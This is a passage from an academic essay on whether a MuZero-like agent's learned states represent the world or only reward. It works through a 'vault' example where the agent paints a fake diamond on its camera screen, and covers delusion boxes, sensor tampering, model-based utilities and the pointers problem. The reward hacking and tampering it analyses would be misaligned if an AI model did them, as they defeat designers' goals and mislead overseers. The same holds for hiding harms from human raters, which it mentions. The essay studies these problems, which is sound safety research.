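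In the standard example, certain cells in a frog's eye fire when something small and dark moves past, and the frog snaps at it. The firing might stand for a dark shape or for food. The distance problem is how to choose between nearer and more distant causes when deciding what a state stands for. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that Karen Neander emphasises the system that produces a state, while Millikan emphasises the system that uses it. These approaches tend to give different answers for the frog, because its cells respond to dark shapes but its stomach needs food.

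In the vault, the encoder produces M, and the heads, the latent dynamics and the search use it. The encoder responds to the image on the screen, so if the producer determines M's content, that content is "the screen shows a diamond". For the frog, looking at the user instead changes the content from the dark shape to food, because food is what matters to the frog and the dark shape is a sign of it. The same change of focus doesn't make M's content about the diamond itself, because training has shaped the search to earn reward, and the reward depends on the image on the screen, whether or not there is a diamond behind it.

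Shea calls an outcome a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, meaning from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and if either a process such as learning has stabilised it or someone designed the system to produce it. The vault agent's designer wanted diamonds, but the agent doesn't produce them robustly, because it paints whenever it can. The designer's intention therefore doesn't make "diamond in the vault" a task function. Filling the screen is one, since the agent learned to do it for reward and would fetch a diamond if the paint ran out.

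If painting were impossible, the agent would robustly fill the vault with diamonds, and that outcome could also be a task function. So what the agent's states stand for can depend on which shortcuts are available in its environment.

### What explains the agent's success

On Shea's theory, a state stands for the condition whose correlation with it helps explain how the system performs its task functions. The explanation must be unmediated, meaning it must not rely on a further correlation between that condition and another one.

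Shea illustrates this with a toy vehicle that moves along a workbench until it reaches a charging point. One component, $r$, correlates with the vehicle's position, and another, $t$, with the location of the charging point. The difference $\delta = t - r$ sets the speed. If light falls on the bench from one side, $r$ also correlates with brightness. But brightness explains the vehicle's arrival only because it varies with position, so $r$ stands for position. Similarly, the frog's cells stand for food, since their correlation with dark things explains the frog's survival only because dark things are usually food.

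M's correlation with diamonds explains the agent's reward only if we add that a diamond fills the screen, so M does not stand for a diamond. "Diamond or picture" needs the same addition, and Shea also considers complex disjunctive properties poor candidates for causal explanations. The remaining candidates are the screen and the reward. Shea does not expect his theory to separate every pair of candidates. He leaves it indeterminate whether $t$ stands for the location of the charging point or of something worth reaching, because the two always coincide for this vehicle. Likewise, the screen and the reward always coincide in the vault.

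Shea also offers a fallible test, which is to strengthen or weaken the correlation between a state and some condition and see how the system's success changes. If we made M a better sign of diamonds, so that a picture produced the same latent state as an empty vault, the agent would keep painting in front of a finished picture, losing 0.1 reward per step and gaining nothing. If instead M sometimes occurred by mistake in an empty vault, the agent would wait there without reward, so making M a more reliable sign that the screen shows a diamond would increase its reward. The test therefore supports "the screen shows a diamond" as the content of M and counts against "diamond".

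Keeping T and P apart does not necessarily change this. The latent state for T then correlates perfectly with a diamond, but if the agent waits in both T and P and values them equally, that correlation explains none of the agent's success. So on Shea's theory, the state does not stand for a diamond. Dretske's theory gives the same result, because the agent never learned to behave differently in the two latent states.

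In the version where the picture never falls, the difference does affect behaviour, but how long the screen stays filled explains the agent's success. The two latent states would stand for something like "filled for now" and "filled for good".

Shea reports in his replies to reviewers that Frances Egan objects that his theory has an unrecognised pragmatic element and that the contents it assigns explain nothing. The vault shows why someone might think contents explain nothing, since once we know that M correlates with the screen and that the screen triggers reward, it is hard to see what we add by saying that M stands for the screen. In the book, Shea maintains that facts about causal explanation are objective, so content does not depend on anyone's interests. He also argues that content is useful in a distinctive way, because correct representation explains success and misrepresentation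 explains failure.

### Latent dynamics as a map

The theories above mostly ignore the relations between MuZero's latent states. Shea's book has a separate account for such cases, based on structural correspondence, in which a relation among internal states matches a relation among things in the world. Such correspondences are easy to find. For example, under some mapping, the pebbles on a London parade ground correspond to the towns and rivers of India. For a correspondence to give states their content, later processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, the relation in the world must matter to the task, and the match between them must help to explain the system's success.

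Shea's main example is the rat's place cells, each of which fires at a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, and the rat uses these links to choose short routes to food. Joint activation of two cells therefore represents that their places are close together. Honeybees, by contrast, make no use of the relation between their dances. Dances for different directions resemble each other systematically, but the bees that follow a dance do not compare it with others.

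In MuZero, the internal relation is the dynamics network's transition from one latent state to another, given an action. The relation in the world is the transition from one situation to another under the same action. The search uses the internal transitions to choose a move, so it is sensitive to them. If they match the real transitions closely enough to explain the agent's success, the model represents facts such as "painting fills the screen" and does more than predict reward. The umbrella stall's takings did not represent facts in this way.

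The account also covers latent states that only the dynamics network produces. Shea gives the example of an unlabelled dot on a map, which refers to a particular place because of its position relative to everything else on it. An imagined latent state could refer to a future situation in the same way, through the actions that lead to it from the present one.

Whether a trained model has this structure is an empirical question. The diagonal steps in Grimm and colleagues' Four Rooms experiment match no real transitions, so a match with real transitions can't explain why the policy was optimal. De Vries and colleagues' finding that the dynamics network's latent states lie far from the encoder's is less of a problem, because two latent states can stand for the same environment state, provided that the rest of the model connects both of them to the right states.

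The vault's map has two places if the encoder merges T and P, and three if it keeps them apart. With three places, the search follows different links for fetching and painting, which is the best case for saying that a latent state stands for a diamond. But the map with two places explains the agent's success equally well, so Shea's theory gives no reason to prefer the finer reading.

### Whether the state can be wrong about anything except reward

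There is a direct argument that MuZero's latent states are only about reward and the quantities derived from it. A state can be about something only if it can be wrong about it, and what counts as wrong depends on what learning would correct. MuZero's training corrects only errors about reward, value and policy.

Buckner's own theory supports the step about learning. He defines a state's content as the property that the state would probably come to indicate better if error-correcting learning changed it. Suppose an animal mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. It expects quacking and feathers, and when they don't appear, it revises how it recognises ducks. These revisions make the state a better indicator of ducks, so the state stood for ducks even when the decoy triggered it.

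When the vault agent has painted a picture, its model predicts a reward of 1 and the agent receives 1. There is no error to correct, so more training won't make M a better sign of diamonds. If M occurred when the vault was empty and there was no picture, the agent would receive no reward, and training would correct the error. Under Buckner's definition, M therefore has the content "the screen shows a diamond", or whatever else predicts reward equally well.

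Buckner's theory only partly fits MuZero. It concerns agents that predict their own sensory input, and it sets aside training in which an outside source supplies the right answers. MuZero predicts rewards but not images. A model that also had to predict the second camera's next image would fit better. If it predicted a diamond after painting, the camera's image would show the picture instead, and the prediction error would correct the model. On Buckner's theory, an added loss can therefore change what a latent state refers to as well as what information it carries.

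The argument that the content is only reward fails as a general claim, because it confuses how a mistake is detected with what the mistake is about. A ship's navigator who learns only whether the ship arrived on time can still have a reef in the wrong place on the chart, and a late arrival can reveal that mistake about the reef. Similarly, MuZero's Go training compares predictions with the result of the game and the search's choices, never with the board. If the latent state leaves out a stone that decides the game, the predicted value is wrong, and training can reduce the error by making the latent state represent the stone. The latent state then predicts reward successfully because it tracks a cause of the reward.

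The argument would also have implausible consequences for animals. Natural selection acts only on survival and reproduction. If a state could be about only what the selecting process measures, the frog's cells would be about offspring, and so would every other evolved state in its brain. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* makes a similar distinction about desire. It holds that a monkey desires juice if and only if its reward system responds to indicators of juice. The desire is for juice, even though reward makes it a desire.

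This reply works only for facts that affect the training errors. In T, the diamond is a cause of the reward, but replacing it with a picture does not change those errors. The reply therefore supports the claim that MuZero represents stones in Go. In the vault, it supports reading the latent state as "the screen shows a diamond", but not as "diamond".

The reply also depends on the assumption that the model predicts reward by tracking each cause of reward separately. A network might predict the results of Go games from broad patterns without any component that corresponds to a particular stone. Its errors would then be harder to describe as mistakes about that stone.

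### Prediction errors as representations of representations

Learning also involves a signal whose content seems to concern the agent's own expectations. The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it expected. For an action $a$ that earns an immediate reward $r$, the error and the update are

$$\delta = r - q(a), \qquad q(a) \leftarrow q(a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

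where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the agent expects 5 and receives 7, the error is 2, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the expectation rises to 5.2. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a similar signal in monkeys. Dopamine neurons fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly, did not respond to juice that a cue had predicted, and fired less when predicted juice failed to arrive.

Shea (2012) argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that reward prediction errors represent the contents of other representations. His test is whether the conditions under which a signal is correct involve another representation's content. For example, a remark that the price on a tag is lower than last week's concerns what the tag represents, not just the tag itself, as a remark about its red print would. Shea thinks the prediction error passes this test because it is correct only if the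 expected reward differs from the feedback by the right amount. It also has a directive content, which is to revise the expectation up or down in proportion.

If Shea is right, the expectation must already represent something, which he takes to be the average reward for an action. That supports the view that a value head represents reward, but leaves open what the latent state behind the value head represents. A blog post with the same title as Shea's paper, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), accepts his argument but finds it less clear how the expectations are structured. It says the brain probably doesn't store a separate value for every possible option, and may generate many of them when needed, partly by simulation.

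A sceptic could say that the signal describes the world directly, for example by indicating that the action's reward was 2 higher than usual. Shea's toy vehicle shows that a difference between two internal quantities need not be about those quantities, since its $\delta = t - r$ stands for a distance on the bench. The best reply is that the vehicle's $\delta$ drives its wheels, whereas a prediction error changes a stored expectation, and it is hard to explain why that change is appropriate without mentioning what the expectation represents.

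The argument is harder to apply to MuZero. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* observes that Shea's case relies on a model-free framework, where the error is about a single estimate of expected reward for each behaviour. One loss trains all three of MuZero's networks, so it is unclear which representation the error would be about. The training program also computes this loss outside these networks, and the search never uses it.

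In 2018, Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman proposed that dopamine signals errors in sensory predictions as well as reward predictions, because several experiments had found dopamine activity that reward did not explain. If they are right, dopamine helps animals correct their sensory predictions, which MuZero's loss does not train. An argument that animals represent more of the world than reward would then not automatically apply to MuZero.

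### Three criteria for neural networks

The theories above leave researchers to work out how to test a particular network. Harding addresses this for language models, with a scheme that applies to any network whose earlier layers produce a vector that later layers use. The vector represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the vector carries information about the property.
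- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the vector can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Probes can test for information. To test for use, researchers remove the information while changing the rest of the vector as little as possible, and see whether performance falls. To test for misrepresentation, they alter the vector and see whether the later layers process the input as if it had a different property. Harding's example is a language model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". The model may have misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, in which case correcting the vector should fix the error.

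Harding suggests that people who study language models can treat the criteria as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments. She does not present them as strictly so, since theories of content would specify them differently.

In the vault, "the screen shows a diamond" meets all three criteria. If we replace M with the latent state for an empty vault when the screen already shows a diamond, the agent loses reward by painting a picture it doesn't need. "Diamond present" fails if the agent treats T and P alike, even when the encoder keeps them apart. A probe could then detect the diamond perfectly, but swapping the two latent states would not change the agent's behaviour or its reward.

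Most results on MuZero's latent states show only what information the states contain. Decoded Go boards show that the states can encode the positions of the stones, but not that the search uses the positions in that form. Li and colleagues came closer to meeting all three criteria with their Othello networks, because when they altered the board a network represented, its predicted moves changed to match.

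### Where the accounts agree and where they differ

The table applies each account to the original vault, where the picture and the diamond last equally long. In the last column, the encoder distinguishes T from P, but the agent treats them alike.

| Account | Content of the merged state M | Content of the separate state for T |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | Diamond or picture | Diamond |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | The screen shows a diamond | The second camera shows a diamond |
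| Dretske's recruited indicators | The screen or the reward | The same as for P |
| Function of the producer (Neander) | The screen shows a diamond | The same as for P |
| Function for the user (Millikan) | A condition that brings reward | The same as for P |
| Shea's unmediated explanation | The screen or the reward | The same as for P |
| Buckner's error correction | Whatever best predicts reward | The same as for P |

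M doesn't stand for a diamond under any of the accounts, so the picture isn't a mistake under any of them. This agreement matters more than the differences in the middle column, because a diamond on the screen and the reward always go together in the vault. If the agent could trigger the reward without using the screen, "the screen shows a diamond" would be wrong in some states where "reward to come" was right, and whether the latent state was mistaken would depend on the account.

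The accounts differ more in the last column. If causes alone determine content, an encoder that happens to keep T and P apart already represents the diamond. If content depends on what learning selected or what the agent uses, this separation is not enough, and the diamond would also have to affect what the agent does. These functional accounts are more convincing, because a theory based on causes alone cannot explain mistakes well.

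A designer can also decide what a latent state represents. Shea accepts that a database may represent whatever its programmer intends it to. A designer who labels M "diamond" can therefore call the picture a mistake. But the agent's training and search don't use the label, so the agent will still paint the picture.

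## Utility functions defined on a learned model

A utility function on latent states, unlike a label, changes what the agent does if the search maximises it instead of reward. Proposals of this kind predate MuZero and came from work on idealised agents, partly in response to a thought experiment about agents that control their own inputs.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, which the box converts into the observation the agent receives, $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. The agent supplies the program $d_t$ as part of its action. At first the program leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that always reports the highest reward. The box stands for anything that gives an agent control over its own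 inputs, such as access to the hardware that issues its reward. It is more powerful than the picture in the vault example, which the second camera reveals, because the box could rewrite the images from both cameras.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent assigns to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box earns 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Not using it earns $\bar r$ if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't. The expected values per step therefore satisfy

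$$v_{\text{use}} \geq p, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} \leq p\,\bar r + (1-p)$$

An agent that maximises reward uses the box at the latest when

$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

The threshold is 2/3 if $\bar r = 0.5$ and about 0.91 if $\bar r = 0.9$. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make $p$ as high as necessary. They present the result as an argument, not a full proof.

Removing the reward signal does not solve the problem. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose goal is a function of its observations, and it programs the delusion box to show the observations that count as success. An agent that seeks to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Of their four agents, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing new about the inner environment from a program it wrote itself. In the short note *Wireheading,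 the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) treats the box as the natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to agents without a reward signal.

### Hibbard's proposal

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes that agents should compute utility from a model that they infer from their observations and actions. He compares this to how he judges the well-being of his dogs when they are out of sight, based on his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. A film on television changes what he sees, but not what he believes about the real world.

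The agent first finds the most probable model of its whole history $h$. A model $m$ is a program that may use randomness, and $|m|$ is its length in bits:

$$\hat m(h) = \arg\max_{m}\; P(h \mid m)\, 2^{-|m|}$$

The first factor is the probability that the model would produce the observations in $h$, given the agent's actions. The second favours short programs. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A model that produces 1 with probability 0.8 gives this history a probability of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$, while a fair coin gives it 0.125. The coin scores higher overall if its program is at least one bit shorter. After 300 observations in the same proportions, the 0.8 model gives the history about 11 times the probability that the coin does, which is enough to outweigh a program three bits longer.

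The agent then computes utility from the model's internal states:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P\bigl(z \mid h, \hat m(h)\bigr)\; u_{\hat m}(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible sequence of internal states, and $u_{\hat m}$ assigns it a utility. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 that the vault contains a diamond, and the utility is 1 for a diamond and 0 otherwise, then $u(h) = 0.7$. The agent chooses actions that maximise the expected discounted sum of $u$ over future histories. It starts without a model, so it first follows a training utility that makes it learn one, and later switches to $u$.

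Because the agent infers the model from its history, $u$ is still a function of observations and actions. The actions are essential because, if the history records that the agent switched on the delusion box, the model can represent the box as the source of the resulting observations.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, place Hibbard's functions in a wider class of utilities over histories. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and normally maximises reward. Wyeth and Hutter extend it to any continuous utility function and prove that an optimal policy exists. The theorem covers a utility about screens as well as one about diamonds, so it does not help a designer choose between them.

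### A worked example

One of Hibbard's two examples has a true-or-false variable, which we can picture as a lamp. The lamp keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent sees the lamp unless it switches on the delusion box, in which case it sees whatever setting it chooses. At each step the agent also guesses the lamp's next setting and receives a utility of 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

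The agent discovers the lamp by experimenting with the box, without the designer building the lamp into the model. If the agent sees the lamp change, uses the box for a step or two and then switches the box off, the earlier setting reappears. Something other than the observation must have stored that setting, so the most probable model contains a separate variable for the lamp. The designer's specification, "the environment variable that is observed", matches this variable.

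With the box off, the agent can be sure of three guesses in every four and gets the other right half the time, so its average utility is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

If the box is always on, the agent can't follow the lamp, and the average falls to 0.5. If the utility instead compared the guess with what the agent sees, the box would make every guess right and raise the average to 1. The same agent would therefore avoid leaving the box always on under the first utility but choose to do so under the second.

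This protection works only when the agent needs information. The agent needs to look at the lamp only once every four steps, so it could use the box for the other three without missing anything it needs. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment may not need to keep observing at all. He gives examples but does not prove in general that such agents avoid delusion.

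An agent might also replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that it won't if the discount factor is constant, the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges every change by its current utility function, so the result also holds for utilities that are not model-based.

### What the designer must know in advance

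Hibbard distinguishes three cases of prior knowledge:

- The designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, and can write the model and the utility function before the agent starts.
- The designer knows something about the environment, but it is too complex to program in advance. Hibbard puts the physical world in this category.
- The designer knows nothing about the environment. A model-based utility function is then impossible to define.

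Other kinds of utility have the same difficulty in the last case. A designer without knowledge of the environment can't choose a good function of observations either. Hibbard adds that a reward signal that accurately specifies what the agent should do already contains significant knowledge.

For an agent in the physical world, the designer writes a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and supports it with descriptions, photographs or recordings. A matching procedure then searches the learned model for the corresponding structure. Hibbard assumes that such procedures exist and does not describe them. The match may change as the agent learns more. If there is no match, the agent either fails or keeps learning, which may produce one.

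MuZero belongs in the middle category even when it plays chess. Its designers know the rules, but MuZero learns its own model, so they cannot tell from the rules which latent states represent a captured queen.

Hibbard's proposal therefore requires the agent to choose its model for how well it explains the observations, not how well it predicts reward. It also requires the designer's specification to match some structure in that model.

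### Does a value-equivalent model explain the observations?

MuZero's model can't meet this demand as it stands, because it assigns no probabilities to observations and so leaves $P(h \mid m)$ undefined. The models that Grimm and colleagues study do predict the next state, so $P(h \mid m)$ can be computed for them if the agent observes the states. In the earlier loop, A leads to B and B leads to A, but one proper value-equivalent model has each state leading to itself. Because that model gives a probability of 0 to seeing B after A, Hibbard's formula would rule it out after a single step, even though all its values are correct.

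The vault shows the difference more gradually. Compare a model with the states E, T and P to one that merges T and P. Both predict every reward equally well. Suppose the second camera has shown a diamond at 20 steps and a picture at 80. The merged model can do no better than give these views fixed probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 whenever the vault is not empty. Its probability for the sequence of views is

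$$0.2^{20} \times 0.8^{80} \approx 2^{-72}$$

The three-state model predicts each view with certainty, because the agent's last action in the empty vault determines whether a diamond or a picture follows. Hibbard's formula therefore selects the three-state model unless its program is more than about 72 bits longer, and this threshold rises with more observations.

Choosing a model by how well it explains observations has limits too. Without the second camera, every history has the same probability under both models, so Hibbard's formula favours the one with the shorter program, which will normally be the merged model. A preference for short programs would therefore encourage the merger, whereas training on reward and value merely allows it.

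In his 2013 note, Hibbard accepts that a model-based utility function needs an accurate model, but argues that inaccurate models cause simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. His argument is less reassuring for value-equivalent models, because their errors may cause no visible failure until the designer replaces the reward.

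### Does the specification match anything?

If the encoder merges T and P, nothing in the model matches "diamond in the vault", but a practical matching procedure might still appear to succeed. If the designer supplies photographs of vaults with diamonds, the encoder maps them all to the merged state M, which looks like a perfect match. Photographs of painted diamonds would reveal the error, but only a designer who had thought of that trick would include them.

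An encoder that separates T from P makes a match possible, but the match must also hold for the latent states that the dynamics network predicts. As earlier examples showed, the predicted states may lie in a different region from the encoder's output or, when outcomes are random, represent none of the possible outcomes.

The designer also has to understand the model well enough to check the match. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a good utility function may be very hard to specify if the agent's representation of states is opaque, as in a neural network. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, expects future systems to learn models more complex than people's mental models, which would make safeguards difficult to design. MuZero's latent states are already opaque, even in games whose rules people know completely.

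### State-based utilities that favour delusion

Even with a suitable model, a designer can choose a function that rewards delusion. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter divide a state $s$ into an inner state $\check s$, which includes facts such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion function $d_s$, which describes how the agent's sensors alter the reward. If the utility depends only on the inner state, the expected utility of an action is

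$$V(a) = \sum_{\check s} B(\check s \mid a)\, u(\check s)$$

where $B$ is the agent's own estimate of the probabilities. The delusion function has dropped out, so altering the sensors brings no benefit in itself.

But the sensors are part of the world, and a utility over states can depend on them. Everitt and Hutter give the example

$$u_{RL}(s) = d_s\bigl(u'(s)\bigr)$$

where $u'$ produces the original reward and $d_s$ turns it into the reward that the sensors report. In chess, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the two kinds of utility compare as follows:

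| State | Utility of the board position | Utility of the reported reward |
|---|---|---|
| Game won, sensors intact | 1 | 1 |
| Game lost, sensors intact | −1 | −1 |
| Game lost, sensors always report 1 | −1 | 1 |

Both utilities are functions of the state, but an agent that maximises the one in the last column can succeed by altering its sensors. Defining utility on states therefore does not by itself remove the incentive to alter them. If altering the sensors changes the utility of each inner state by at most $\varepsilon$, however, the agent can gain at most $\varepsilon$ in expected utility by doing so.

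Everitt and Hutter report a private reply from Hibbard, who argues that his model-based functions differ in spirit from utilities over inner states. They respond that a similar argument against wireheading seems to apply to both. In Hibbard's examples, however, the agent avoids the box because it needs information, whereas Everitt and Hutter's result follows from leaving the sensors out of the utility. Hibbard's method still does not exclude their counterexample, because a designer could specify "the number that the reward sensor reports", and an accurate model of the agent's surroundings might well contain a matching structure.

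This is a particular danger for a latent state trained on reward, which has to preserve what predicts the reported reward but doesn't have to preserve the inner state the designer cares about.

### Carrying a utility over to a new model

A utility function defined on one model may be undefined on the model that replaces it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that a model recognises. For example, a designer might define an agent's goal about temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it has to reinterpret the goal.

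His method translates the new states into the old ones. For each new state $s_1$, a map $\sigma$ gives a probability to every old state $s_0$, and the new utility is the average

$$U_1(s_1) = \sum_{s_0} \sigma(s_0 \mid s_1)\, U_0(s_0)$$

A second map, $\sigma'$, translates in the other direction. The aim is to let each model simulate the other. To predict an action's result in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. If $T_0^a$ and $T_1^a$ contain the two models' transition probabilities for action $a$, the maps should satisfy, as nearly as possible,

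$$T_1^a \approx \sigma' T_0^a \sigma, \qquad T_0^a \approx \sigma T_1^a \sigma'$$

The two models should also predict the same observations after translation. De Blanc measures the total mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence and searches for maps that reduce it.

His example is an agent in a corridor that it models as four squares. It can see when it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten searches, each end of the new model matched the same end of the old one, and the new middle square matched each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about one half. The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect. If the goal had been the third of the four squares, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new fourth square and about 0.5 to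 the middle one.

The method works only for models that have finitely many states and share the same sensors and actions. De Blanc describes it as ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also requires both models to predict observations, which MuZero's model does not do.

In the vault example, a translation can succeed formally and still fail to preserve the goal. Suppose the old model distinguishes T from P and the new one merges them into M. The map translates M into a mixture of the two, so "diamond in the vault" receives an intermediate utility in M, perhaps 0.5. That doesn't favour fetching over painting, so the agent still paints. Now suppose the old model has only M, with a utility of 1, and the agent later learns to distinguish T from P. Both new states translate into M and receive a utility of 1, so the more detailed model does not correct the goal that the designer defined on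 the coarser one.

### Values that concern another model's variables

The designer's own concepts are also part of a model. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables, which are the parts of a person's world model that the person infers rather than observes directly. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they will never find out. They care about the friend's actual happiness, not their estimate of it. But a person can also care about the happiness of ghosts, and if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to that variable.

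Wentworth represents a person as an agent that maximises the expected value of $u(X)$, where $X$ are the variables in that person's model. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the environment, or in another model, correspond to $X$, and to say what makes the correspondence correct. Without this correspondence, a utility function can be clear within the person's model but give an AI system no usable goal.

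Asking people to judge outcomes does not avoid the problem. If an AI system shows them pictures of possible worlds, they may rank a world with a hidden genocide as highly as one without. The system might then learn to keep mass graves out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but they would have to predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit their concepts. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which may not have existed in a premodern thinker's model of the world.

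An agent that learns values from people could also change those people. In his 2014 book, Hibbard argues that a utility function with three arguments can avoid this by evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. The agent still needs a model in which it can find people and their values.

The pointers problem means that a specification in Hibbard's matching procedure has to connect the designer's model to the agent's, and either model may lack something the other contains. Wentworth is somewhat optimistic about concepts such as "tree". Trees form a recurring pattern, and examining one gives information about others, so a system with very different concepts could still discover the pattern because it helps with prediction. This argument applies best to models that predict observations, because a value-equivalent model needs the concept of a tree only if trees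 affect reward.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay objects to solving the problem with a general rule for matching models, arguing that how to translate a person's values after their model changes depends on what that person would endorse. The corridor example supports this objection because the new middle square resembles two of the old squares equally well. The structure of the models can't determine whether someone who wanted to stand on one of those old squares would be satisfied with the new one.

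## Whether a learned reward predictor is a utility about the world

Finding the designer's concept inside a learned model is hard, so a designer may prefer to use a function the agent already has, the reward head. The head assigns a number to each latent state and action, and the search selects plans with high numbers. Since the head computes its output from the model's state, it has the form of Hibbard's model-based utility function. The usual objection is that the head only moves the reward signal inside the agent, and the agent will tamper with it as readily as before.

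### The argument in four premises

The objection rests on four premises:

1. Search: the agent ranks plans by the reward that the head predicts over imagined latent states.
2. Fitting: training fits the head to the rewards that the agent received, so a perfectly trained head outputs the expected reward.
3. Tampering: altering the signal raises the reward that the agent receives.
4. Learning: the head has learned this from experience, or generalises to it.

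Plans to tamper therefore rank high.

The fitting premise follows from the loss. Suppose the head outputs $c$ for a latent state $z$ and action $a$, and the agent receives a reward $R$. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(R-c)^2 \mid z,a\bigr] = \operatorname{Var}(R \mid z,a) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[R \mid z,a] - c\bigr)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c$ equals the expected reward. The formula does not depend on how the reward came about, so a reward of 1 for a real diamond and a reward of 1 for a picture of one are the same target.

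In the vault example, suppose the encoder maps the diamond (T) and the picture (P) to different latent states. The agent has received 1 for waiting in either state, so the head outputs 1 for both. Painting still scores slightly higher than fetching, so the agent paints. The head's output doesn't depend on the difference between the two latent states, but another function of the same latent state could score T at 1 and P at 0.

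The argument is sound for an agent that has painted many pictures, but much less certain for one that has never tried painting or one whose search depends on more than the reward head.

### What else steers the search

In MuZero, much of a plan's score comes from the value head. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and every step earns a reward of 1, the discounted total is 100. A search that looks five steps ahead gets about 4.9 of this from the reward head and 95.1 from the value head. In board games, MuZero doesn't train a reward prediction.

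This doesn't make the agent's goal any more about the world, because training fits the value head to received rewards too. But it can keep the search from finding a way to tamper. Suppose tampering takes eight steps and the search looks five steps ahead. For the fifth state, the value head outputs roughly the reward the agent got from such states in the past, when it went back to its ordinary work, so the plan's estimated value leaves out the reward from tampering. The policy network has a similar effect, because the search seldom tries actions that the network rates as unlikely. Both obstacles shrink once the agent has tampered by chance, because the stored games then contain the high rewards that followed.

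Contributors to an online forum have argued over whether an agent like MuZero contains a utility function that a designer could replace. One proposed doing this in Minecraft by training the world model until it matches the game, finding the part of its state that represents diamond tools, writing a function that counts them, and training the rest of the agent with this count instead of the score. A critic replied that a training signal is not a goal, and that nobody knows how the trained agent's goals would relate to the count. The proposer answered that the count is hand-written code that the planner uses directly, so learning can't corrupt it.

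The proposer is right that the planner's code has a definite place for such a number. But MuZero's parts are hard to separate, because the reward used in training also shapes the value head and policy network. If a designer replaced only the reward head, most of the score in the example above would still come from a value head trained on the old goal. Retraining the value head and policy network would fix this, but the critic's doubt would then apply to them. The recipe also starts with a model that matches the game, which training on reward and value doesn't guarantee.

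### Tampering that the agent has not tried

Suppose the vault agent trains before any paint is available. The head has never had a target for P, so its output there, $x$, depends on how the network generalises. If the agent's value estimates agree with the head, fetching beats painting whenever

$$-0.2 + \frac{0.9}{0.19} > -0.1 + \frac{0.9\,x}{0.19}, \qquad\text{that is, } x < 0.979$$

The agent could know exactly what painting does and still fetch, because its own head scores the result too low.

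Steve Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that an agent's learned desires needn't include a desire for reward. By desires he means whatever leads an agent to choose one available plan over another. In a model-based agent, they attach to concepts in the world model, and a simple learning rule adjusts them to match the reward signal. The signal itself is just one concept they might attach to. He therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, in which the agent desires nothing else. He expects the weak kind to be more likely, and gives three considerations that affect whether a drive appears:

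- Timing: if learning credits whatever came slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself is poorly placed to get the credit.
- "Finders keepers": once one concept predicts a reward accurately, there is no error left, so a concept learned later gets no credit.
- Priors: learning may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract concepts. In the vault, this would favour the screen over the diamond.

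The order of learning can matter a lot, as a small model shows. Suppose the head adds a weight $w_s$ if the screen shows a diamond and a weight $w_d$ if the vault contains one. Before paint is available, the two always occur together, so any weights that sum to 1 predict the reward perfectly. If the head learned about diamonds first, the weights might be $w_s = 0$ and $w_d = 1$, and the head would score a picture of a diamond at 0. If both weights grew equally, it would score the picture at 0.5. In either case, the agent fetches the diamond. If instead $w_s = 1$ and $w_d = 0$, the agent paints at the first opportunity, even though it has never been rewarded for a picture.

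The agent prefers fetching only as long as it avoids pictures. Suppose the head stores a separate number for P, starting at 0, and moves it a tenth of the way towards each reward received. The number passes 0.979 after 37 steps in P. A picture lasts ten steps on average, so about four pictures are enough to reach that value. In the model with two weights, only $w_s = 1$ and $w_d = 0$ fit both T and P, and the model learns these weights with enough experience of both.

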